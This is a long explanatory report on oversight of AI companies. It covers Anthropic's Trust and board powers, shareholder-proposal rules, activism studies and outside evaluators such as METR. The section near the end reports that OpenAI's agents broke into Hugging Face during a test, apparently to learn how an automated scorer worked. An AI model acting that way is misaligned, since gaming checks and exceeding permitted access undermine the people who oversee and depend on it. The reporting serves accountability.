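The Trust elects most of Anthropic's board and has the right to choose those directors independently of management. Because a single holder elects the majority, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Reuters reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on the nominating committee, where she helps choose the other directors.

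### When most of the founders have left

The founders' share lapses if too many of them leave. Until then, each departure concentrates the share's voting power among those who remain. With seven founders, four can direct the vote, but if two leave, three of the remaining five are enough.

Once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares expire too. Public shareholders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not, and the board would have staggered three-year terms. On a seven-seat board, perhaps one of the three seats outside the Trust's control would come up each year, so shareholders would need about three annual meetings to replace all three directors, and would still have only a minority. If the Trust can still remove its own directors mid-term, the staggered terms would hardly slow it down.

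On paper, the Trust becomes the most powerful body at Anthropic once most of the founders have retired. That may take decades. The Straits Times noted that all seven had stayed together in the five years since starting the company. Anthropic could face many of the decisions it created the Trust for before any of them leaves.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This protection would be limited, because the provisions leave directors wide discretion and the new holder could elect directors who used it differently.

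### Who can overrule the trustees?

In 2023 Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change or undo it without the trustees' agreement. Critics argued that this might leave the Trust powerless, since Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and the founders could together abolish the Trust, the trustees could do only what those parties would tolerate.

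Later accounts of this override seem to contradict one another, but they describe different documents.

The older charter contained a "Transfer Approval Threshold", a supermajority of stockholders set at 75% and later at 85%. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that changing the charter's sections on Class T stock required both that supermajority and the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board this means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of the Trust's directors would have had to agree.

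By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the Trust. One clause allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into common stock, which would end the Trust's right to elect directors, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. If shareholders could still dismantle the Trust against its will, loops reasoned, that power had to come from the unpublished trust agreement.

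He also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing to give the founders their special votes. Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus describing those new terms and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Both readings can be correct, because the first concerns the charter before the listing and the second concerns the terms after it.

| Document | How others could override the Trust | Status |
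|---|---|---|
| Charter as read in 2024 | A supermajority of stockholders, set at 75% and then 85% | Replaced |
| Charter of September 2026 | None without the Trust's consent | Replaced at the listing |
| Terms described in the prospectus | Founders and employees acting together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Current |
| Trust agreement | Probably a large majority of shareholders, on loops's reading | Unpublished |

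On current evidence, the trustees can be overruled, but it is less clear how many votes that takes, whether ordinary investors take part, and whether the trustees can delay it. Press accounts of the filing describe Class E stock as voting on limited matters but do not list them all. Changing the Trust could well be one of them, since employees would otherwise have little use for their own class of stock.

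Delaware's rule on class votes may not protect the Trust, because it applies only to charter amendments. If the charter already contains a way to override the Trust, the founders and employees could use it without an amendment.

If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed both who can defeat the trustees and how. Under the older charter, large investors would have had to help. Amazon and Google now hold stock without general votes, and the power to defeat the trustees seems to have moved to people who work at Anthropic. This protects the Trust from an investor who wants faster growth, but not from the founders, who run the company and whose decisions the trustees are most likely to question.

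Founders and employees were also the people who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. They had no vote then, so they threatened to leave. At Anthropic a similar alliance could act through the charter, without the staff having to resign. A vote would do less damage than a walkout but would be easier to use. The employees might not side with the founders. Those who have pledged the most to charity hold most of the Class E votes, and some of them joined because they worry about the technology. If they agreed with the trustees, the founders could not overrule the Trust, at least if the charter is read as requiring both groups to approve.

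Anthropic has not published the trust agreement or the voting agreement. The Trust seems to be a party to the voting agreement, which could bind it to elect particular people. The two documents would show whether the trustees can lose their powers against their will and whether anyone can tell them how to vote. loops hoped that Anthropic would release both with its prospectus, but shortly before the listing, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal found that much about the Trust's arrangements was still secret.

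### What the trustees can do through their directors

A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or president, even after it had filled most of the board. This is accurate but incomplete, because the trustees can choose a majority of the directors, and that majority can dismiss a chief executive.

The trustees would first ask the directors they elected to consider a dismissal, but could not order one, because the directors owe their duties to the company and its mission. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. A sole holder of a class of stock can usually do this in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The new directors would then have to decide for themselves and win the board vote. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could start this process. The founders and employees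 would meanwhile have time to begin an override.

After OpenAI fired Sam Altman, anxious investors and customers questioned Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he told them all that what had happened at OpenAI "can't happen to us". Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could happen to Anthropic, although she considered stability one of the design's aims.

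Her answer now looks more accurate than Israel's, because the Trust elected one director in five when he gave his and now has the right to elect four in seven. Anthropic still differs from OpenAI in two ways. Its directors must take investors' interests into account, so they would find it hard to argue, as Helen Toner did, that destroying the company could serve its mission. The founders can also vote for the other three directors, who would hear the case against a chief executive before any dismissal and could warn staff and investors.

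The Trust has no published right to block a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular release without changing anything else, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors. Managers know that such a drastic power is hard to use in a disagreement about three more weeks of testing.

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples from the charter: Anthropic must tell the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before a majority of the company's shares changes hands. He presumes the notice is meant to let the trustees respond through their directors. It would help most against a sudden sale of the company or its technology. Neither example covers public releases of new versions of Claude, which happen far more often.

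Defenders of the Trust point to another source of information, the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards that trustees have received before its release under Anthropic's safety policy. The company also consults the trustees when it changes the policy. Defenders see the Trust as a backstop for the mission and don't expect it to supervise engineers, which is a fair defence of a body with five part-time members. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a report written by the agent helps the principal only as far as she can judge it, and the Trust has no publicly known technical staff to check one.

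### The people the trustees chose

The first trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left the Trust in 2024 to work for the American government and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Trust later added Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health.

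The trustees now have more experience of government and less knowledge of the technology than before. This need not weaken the Trust, since a former judge may be better than a researcher at noticing when a manager has avoided a question, and most conflicts between a trust and a company are partly legal. But if Anthropic's staff disagree about whether a model might be deceiving its testers, the trustees now have to rely more on other people's opinions.

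The trustees' choice of directors shows the same preference. Shah praised Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Kreps, Liddell and Narasimhan were executives too, and none of the four had made a career in AI safety research.

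The trustees may have chosen the kind of directors whom Anthropic's managers and investors would have picked anyway, in which case the Trust has had no leverage over the board's membership. But the trustees could also have chosen these directors because they would be hard to push aside. OpenAI's outside directors lost in 2023 partly because neither staff nor investors trusted them to run a company through a crisis. Investors might believe a board led by the co-founder of Netflix if it told them that a model was too dangerous to sell.

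Unlike the trustees, the directors they elect are not financially independent of Anthropic. Hastings has 9,410 Anthropic shares, Financial Express reported, worth roughly $700,000 at the marketed price, and Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. That sum is trivial for someone as rich as Hastings, but Liddell's proposed stake is large enough that he could lose a significant amount of money if a product were delayed for long.

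Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's company cannot sell a drug until a regulator has examined the evidence, so he has long experience of products being delayed until they are shown to be safe. Press accounts of the filing do not mention any specialist staff or a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. A committee of two can still achieve a lot if it insists on seeing test results, but Anthropic has not published an example of it doing so.

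### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training of more powerful models to better safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The newsletter also cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast.

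In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and removed its commitment to pause on its own if adequate safety measures were missing, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes. A pause would have cost far more by then. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment, and investors valued it at up to 375 times as much by the time it listed.

Anthropic had created the Trust for decisions like this one, in which a commercial company was weakening a promise made in the public interest when keeping it had become expensive. The board had to approve the change after consulting the trustees, but Anthropic has not published what they advised.

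The trustees might have agreed with the policy. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful competitors could overtake it, and a trustee who cared only about humanity's welfare might prefer a policy that avoided this. The trustees might also have objected and been overruled, because consultation gives them no veto. Directors chosen by the Trust probably held three of the board's six occupied seats that month, which was not enough to outvote the rest.

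The second possibility fits less well with what happened next. The trustees had the right to fill another seat and to replace any of their directors who had voted for the change. They chose Narasimhan that April, and nothing public suggests they wanted him to reverse the policy. No trustee is known to have resigned over it or criticised it publicly. They most likely accepted the change, either because they agreed with it or because they did not think it worth a fight with the founders. The Trust does not have to make public filings, so the reason may never become public.

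Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed the abandoned commitment among the Anthropic actions he found hard to reconcile with its stated concern about safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei responded by citing, among other things, strict filtering to prevent biological misuse, support for a California safety law and the delay of an advanced model called Mythos. These decisions cost Anthropic money, but they are evidence about its managers. Nobody has publicly credited the trustees with the Mythos delay or any of the company's other pauses in 2026.

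Some lawyers worry about the opposite problem, that a trust will use its power too freely. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. By Fortune's count, Anthropic is the third for-profit company to appoint them, after OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it, and the two eventually fought in court.

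The designers wanted trustees with no money at stake so that profit would not sway them. For investors, this also means the trustees would lose no money if they misjudged a danger and wiped out half the company's value. The override guards against that mistake, but it would work just as well against trustees who had judged the danger correctly.

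## Can a nonprofit influence a listed company with a few ordinary shares?

The Trust's power over Anthropic's board comes from the company's charter. A nonprofit that buys a few shares on the stock market gets no such power, but Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules have long let small shareholders put proposals to a vote of all shareholders. Campaigners have done this at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their proposals have rarely passed, and the SEC now wants to abolish the rules.

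### How a shareholder proposal works

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a small shareholder make a listed company include a proposal in the proxy statement and proxy card it sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The statement explains what shareholders will vote on, and the card lets them vote without attending. Using the company's materials saves the shareholder the cost of preparing and distributing separate ones, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains.

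To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Each person may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting.

The company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies often argue that a proposal concerns "ordinary business", meaning day-to-day decisions that belong to managers. A request to change how a company tests one model might fail on this ground, while a request for a report on the dangers of AI has a better chance. A company can also exclude a proposal on much the same subject as a recent one that won less than 5% of the vote. This threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three.

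A company that wants to exclude a shareholder proposal must notify the SEC 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and must justify the exclusion. Until late 2025, companies usually also asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff would not object. Companies and shareholders generally treated the staff's answer as final.

Even a shareholder proposal that wins a majority is usually not binding. State law gives the board the job of running the company, so shareholders normally word their proposals as requests. Directors who ignore a majority may lose votes when they next stand for election, but if the company's founder decides those elections, they can safely ignore the request.

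Many proposals never reach a vote because the shareholder withdraws them after the company offers something, such as a report or a meeting. The SEC complains that shareholders use the rule, or the threat of it, as leverage in negotiations. The complaint is useful evidence for campaigners because it implies that companies make concessions to shareholders who would probably have lost the vote.

### What the SEC changed in 2025 and 2026

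In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on broad social questions, by asking whether the issue was significant for the particular company. On 17 November 2025 they stopped ruling on nearly all exclusions. A company could still get a letter of no objection if it asserted that it had a good reason to exclude the proposal. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this process to a rubber stamp. The staff stopped answering requests of any kind on 14 August 2026.

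A shareholder who disagreed with an exclusion now had to sue. Shareholders filed six such lawsuits in the 2026 season, after about fifty years with hardly any. Three were settled, companies essentially won two, and a shareholder won one. New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the company soon agreed to include it. The animal rights charity PETA sued PepsiCo. A small group that cannot afford a lawyer has no comparable remedy, and a company can take that into account when it decides what to exclude.

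Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than in 2025. Social proposals, the category most likely to cover AI, fell from 209 to 141, and environmental proposals fell from 110 to 75. Corporate governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that shareholders moved to subjects that companies could not easily exclude. The share of proposals that reached a vote rose from 60% to 63.5%, so the new process may have done more to discourage shareholders from filing proposals than to help companies reject them.

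On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and has drawn it into questions of state law. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had complained in July of a "tyranny of the minority". EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports that one individual had filed about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote that season, and that only 8% of his won a majority. These figures show that a few people dominate the process, but not that the other proposals waste investors' time. A board can learn something from a 30% vote that it would not otherwise have heard.

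If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, state law and each company's own documents will decide whether a company must print a proposal. Texas, for example, already lets listed companies require a shareholder to own $1 million of stock, or 3% of the votes, before making a proposal. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) notes activists' fears of a "race to the bottom" among states.

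A charity could still send out its own proxy materials, but a second change would make that less effective. A company cannot now use the proxies it collects to vote against an outside proposal if the proposer has contacted enough shareholders to pass it. Under the proposed rule, it could use each shareholder's proxy this way unless that shareholder ticks a box to refuse, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation*. Suppose shareholders with 60 of 100 votes return the company's card, and those with 10 of these votes tick the box. If the company casts the other 50 against the proposal, it fails even if the remaining 40 votes all support it.

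The public could comment until 20 November. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) urged Congress to oppose the change, and SOC Investment Group also objected. *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) reported that others warned the SEC that shareholders who lose this route will sue more often. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the SEC to adopt the proposal because Republicans appointed all its current members, but thinks opponents may challenge it in court. The 2027 season will probably run on the same terms as 2026.

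### AI proposals and the founders' votes

In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a religious order, filed one of the first shareholder proposals about AI. They asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board concluded that the technology did not threaten civil rights. Later proposals were mostly requests for reports, which investors find easier to support.

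| Meeting | Filer | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2019 | Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood | Stop selling facial recognition to governments | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% |
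| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on how it obtains data for training AI | About 36% |

Arjuna Capital is an investment firm that campaigns on social and environmental issues, and the National Legal and Policy Center is a conservative nonprofit. The conservative proposal did best. It concerned privacy and copyright, which could expose Microsoft to lawsuits, so investors could vote for it without sharing the group's politics. A safety group might likewise win more votes by asking about a company's legal liability for a dangerous model than about the future of humanity. The December 2024 meeting counts towards the 2025 season. For 2026, A&O Shearman's totals do not separate AI proposals from other social ones.

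All the boards recommended voting against these proposals, mostly because they thought their existing policies and reports were enough. Two of the companies later did something close to what the filers wanted, but in both cases other pressure explains the timing better. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder and a year after 97.6% of the votes went against the nuns' proposal. Microsoft published a report on its responsible AI work in May 2024, five months after the first Arjuna vote, but it had already promised the White House such a report in July 2023.

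The Meta and Alphabet results also understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of Meta's votes in 2024. The table below shows Meta's 17% result recalculated without his votes, assuming that he cast them all against the proposal and that every vote in favour came from an outside shareholder. The recalculated figure depends on turnout among outside shareholders.

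| Turnout among outside shareholders | Outside votes cast | All votes cast | Votes in favour (17% of all) | Support among outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 44% |
| 80% | 31.2 | 92.2 | 15.7 | 50% |
| 75% | 29.3 | 90.3 | 15.3 | 52% |

If fewer than about 80% of the outside votes were cast, most of those cast supported the proposal. Turnout at large companies is often around that level, so outside shareholders were roughly evenly divided, even though the proposal lost five to one overall. A campaigner can cite that split in the press or in a meeting with directors, but no one can use it to force Meta to publish a report.

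Zuckerberg's votes also count when Meta decides whether a proposal has won enough support to be resubmitted. After three votes, a proposal needs 25% support, which would take 64% of the outside shareholders' votes if all of them took part.

### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at ExxonMobil

The best-known victory by a tiny shareholder came in an election of directors, whose result is binding. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for the company's twelve-member board, and three won seats. The firm's stake was worth roughly $40 million, and it spent about $12.5 million, almost a third as much, on the campaign to persuade other shareholders.

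Engine No. 1 won because the largest shareholders voted with it. BlackRock supported three of its candidates, and Vanguard and State Street supported two each. These firms run index funds, which hold Exxon for as long as it stays in the index, so they could not sell their shares if they thought the company was badly managed. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, and its returns had lagged for years. Engine No. 1 argued that the board had spent too much on oil projects with poor returns, had no serious plan for a shift to cleaner energy and lacked directors with outside experience of the industry, which its own candidates had. Fund managers could therefore vote for those candidates on financial grounds, even if they did not care about the climate.

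A charity would find Engine No. 1's campaign hard to copy, because the firm had millions to spend and hoped to profit if Exxon's shares rose. A nonprofit that wanted Microsoft to delay a model would have to persuade the same funds that the delay was good for Microsoft's shareholders. That might work after an expensive accident, but it would be much harder while the company was growing fast and nothing had gone wrong.

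The method also works only if no single shareholder controls the company. Exxon had one vote per share and no dominant owner, and the same is broadly true of Amazon and Microsoft. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he could defeat candidates like Engine No. 1's even if every other shareholder backed them.

Exxon then became more combative. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This, a Dutch campaign group, over a climate proposal. The two withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued its case against Arjuna. A judge dismissed the case that June, after Arjuna promised not to submit similar proposals. In 2025 Exxon also got the SEC staff's approval for a programme in which small investors authorise it to vote their shares as the board recommends. The programme would make another campaign like Engine No. 1's harder to win.

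### What studies of activism can show

The strongest results come from activists with much larger stakes than a charity could afford. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006. Share prices rose about 7% more than expected around the time a fund announced its stake, and the funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. But they typically owned about 6% of the company, some 300 times Engine No. 1's share of Exxon. They also chose their targets, and may have picked companies that were about to change anyway.

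*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 private approaches about corporate social responsibility that one large asset manager made to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The asset manager got what it asked for in 18% of them. Share prices rose about 7% more than expected in the year after a successful approach began, and did not react noticeably to failed ones. A nonprofit with a few shares would probably succeed less often, because executives have more reason to respond to a firm that owns a great deal of their company's stock.

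Close votes allow a fairer comparison, since companies where a proposal wins 51% probably resemble those where it wins 49%. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) used this method and found that narrowly passing a governance proposal raised the share price by about 1.3% on the day of the vote. This is good evidence that even a non-binding vote can matter. But investors expect governance proposals such as removing takeover defences to make them money, and AI proposals almost never come close to 50%.

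Small shareholders may achieve most through negotiated withdrawals, but these are also the hardest outcomes to judge. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* (Bauer, Moers and Viehs, 2015) found that institutional investors withdrew their proposals more often than individuals did, which suggests that companies bargain with shareholders who have some standing. But companies settle most readily when a request is easy to meet or they already planned to comply. Researchers would need to know a company's plans before the proposal arrived to tell these cases from real leverage, and companies seldom disclose those plans.

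None of these studies measured whether a company became safer. A rising share price shows that investors liked a change. The price might well fall if a nonprofit persuaded a company to give up revenue for safety.

### Who made Meta change its treatment of children?

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and redesign parts of Facebook and Instagram to settle a child-safety case brought by American states. Meta had been "pushing back for years against shareholder activists" over child safety at its annual meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The activists had asked Meta to set targets for protecting children and report its progress. Their proposals typically won between 15% and 20% of the vote, so perhaps half of outside shareholders backed them. Zuckerberg used his votes to defeat them every time.

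In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in federal and state courts. They alleged that Meta had deliberately made its products addictive to children, misled the public about the harm and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). The eventual agreement included 52 attorneys general, according to Meta (2026). Press reports of the maximum payment range from $17 billion to $18 billion, and the most exact figure is $17.1 billion, from News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).

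Meta denied the allegations but accepted terms far stronger than a report. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing how many likes a minor's posts receive. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can speak directly to the attorneys general. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, some of Meta's will tighten and Meta will pay more.

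Most of the pressure on Meta almost certainly came from litigation. Unlike the activists, the states could demand internal documents, put witnesses on oath and seek enormous penalties, and Meta settled during the trial. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which have automatic protections for young users, in 2024, before the settlement, but the states had already been suing for almost a year.

The proposals could still have helped by putting the problem in front of Meta's directors every year, which made it harder for the board to say it had not known. They also gave journalists and officials a regular occasion to ask about it. But the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public in 2021 gave the states much more information, and a group of attorneys general began investigating Instagram within weeks. On the public evidence, Meta would probably have faced the same case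 without the proposals. The activists would deserve more credit if the states' early files relied on the proposals, or if Meta's board minutes showed that a vote led to a product change before the states sued.

Small shareholders have had more success in court than at Meta's annual meetings. Pension funds with small holdings sued the company's directors for allegedly ignoring a 2012 privacy agreement with federal regulators, after Meta had paid a $5 billion penalty over the same matter. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and Zuckerberg could not use his votes to end it, as he can to defeat a shareholder proposal. LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta* reports that the two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. A source told the Financial Times that the directors'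 insurance was expected to cover the cost, which would have made the settlement less painful for them.

### What can Anthropic's public shareholders do?

Anthropic's public shareholders are in much the same position as Meta's. KSL reported that the Class F share carries a majority of the vote on shareholder proposals generally, and the founders' own shares bring their total to about 61%. If all seven founders opposed a proposal, it could win at most about 39% of the vote.

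Timing is another obstacle. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, would meet the SEC's one-year holding requirement in November 2027, in time for the 2028 annual meeting. The SEC may have rescinded the rule by then. Investors who held voting shares before the listing might qualify sooner.

Under the founders' agreement, if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F share generally votes in proportion to the votes of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The Class A majority would then decide the result. With seven founders, this could happen if three favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained. A campaigner would gain more by persuading four founders than by winning over pension funds, and might gain nearly as much by dividing the founders evenly.

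The Class F share starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic takes it back without payment 450 days later. A campaign like Engine No. 1's could then compete for the seats the Trust does not fill.

For now, a lawsuit is probably the strongest tool that comes with an ordinary Anthropic share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes new Delaware cases against founders' control at Meta and Cloudflare, and notes that Cloudflare's founders tried to gain extra power seven years after the company listed. Anthropic's founders took their extra power before the public bought any shares, and disclosed it, which makes a similar challenge harder.

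Shareholders can also ask a Delaware court to let them inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. And because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they can sue directors who fail to balance profit against its stated purpose. To sue at a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In Anthropic's case, 2% would cost about $22 billion, so the $2 million limit applies, and a foundation could meet it. The smallest of the three foundations that bought FTX's Anthropic shares paid $1 million in 2024. Even it would probably qualify if it still owns them, because Anthropic's valuation rose sixfold in just the fourteen months before the listing. Winning the suit would be much harder, because directors have wide discretion.

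## What leverage do evaluators, watchdogs and campaign groups have?

Most nonprofits that worry about AI own no shares in the companies and will never appoint a director. They can still offer a company something it wants, such as a credible outside opinion on a model, or threaten action it would rather avoid, such as campaigning for a new law or publicly accusing it of breaking an existing one. Their leverage depends on what the company loses by ignoring them.

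### Testing models with the company's permission

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do without supervision and what harm they could cause. Its *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can test a closed model such as Claude as an ordinary customer once it is on sale. But it needs the developer's permission to test the model before release, to use a version without the usual safety restrictions, or to read the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out an answer.

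A company that refuses to give outside evaluators access loses little directly. The European Union's code of practice expects AI companies to give them appropriate access, but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. The company mainly loses independent confirmation of its safety claims, which customers, officials and future shareholders may value, especially after something has gone wrong.

AI companies set most of the terms on which outside evaluators test their models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied an unrestricted version and the raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its summary, so readers could discount the findings accordingly.

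METR got better terms for a wider study earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. A company that declined would have stood out next to three competitors that took part, which may have helped METR negotiate.

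METR's clearest effects are on what companies write about their models, and there is no public evidence that any of its findings has delayed a release. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had examined an unredacted version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. The review probably improved the report, but Anthropic had already released the model.

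Two months later METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence. METR still reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn, and by then it had far more access to the company. This suggests that a single bad review need not end the relationship, though one case cannot show that criticism is safe for every evaluator.

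### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the last, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The researchers therefore could not examine why staff resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, or what anyone had told the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

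OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The researchers also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to them, except where the report noted it.

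METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this concern had affected some of their judgement calls while drafting. Outsiders can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

The researchers nevertheless had some leverage in this investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. They could not force OpenAI to hand over these files, but OpenAI wanted an independent report, and one noting that evidence was missing would have been much less useful to it.

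The outside researchers' conclusion also differed from OpenAI's first account. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The researchers found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The correction was useful, but OpenAI had little reason to resist it.

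METR took no payment for the investigation, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It needed them because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too many for three people to read. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, and warned that it made mistakes. METR could have afforded to buy the credits, as its *Updates* reports that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Donors' money lets METR work without fees from the companies it assesses, which makes it more independent, but it could not have bought the transcripts if OpenAI had refused to share them.

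### Who decides what embedded evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can follow how it trains, tests and uses its models. Dario Amodei wrote that they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

As of 5 October, however, both companies were still privately negotiating for strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would be awkward for an organisation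 like METR that studies several.

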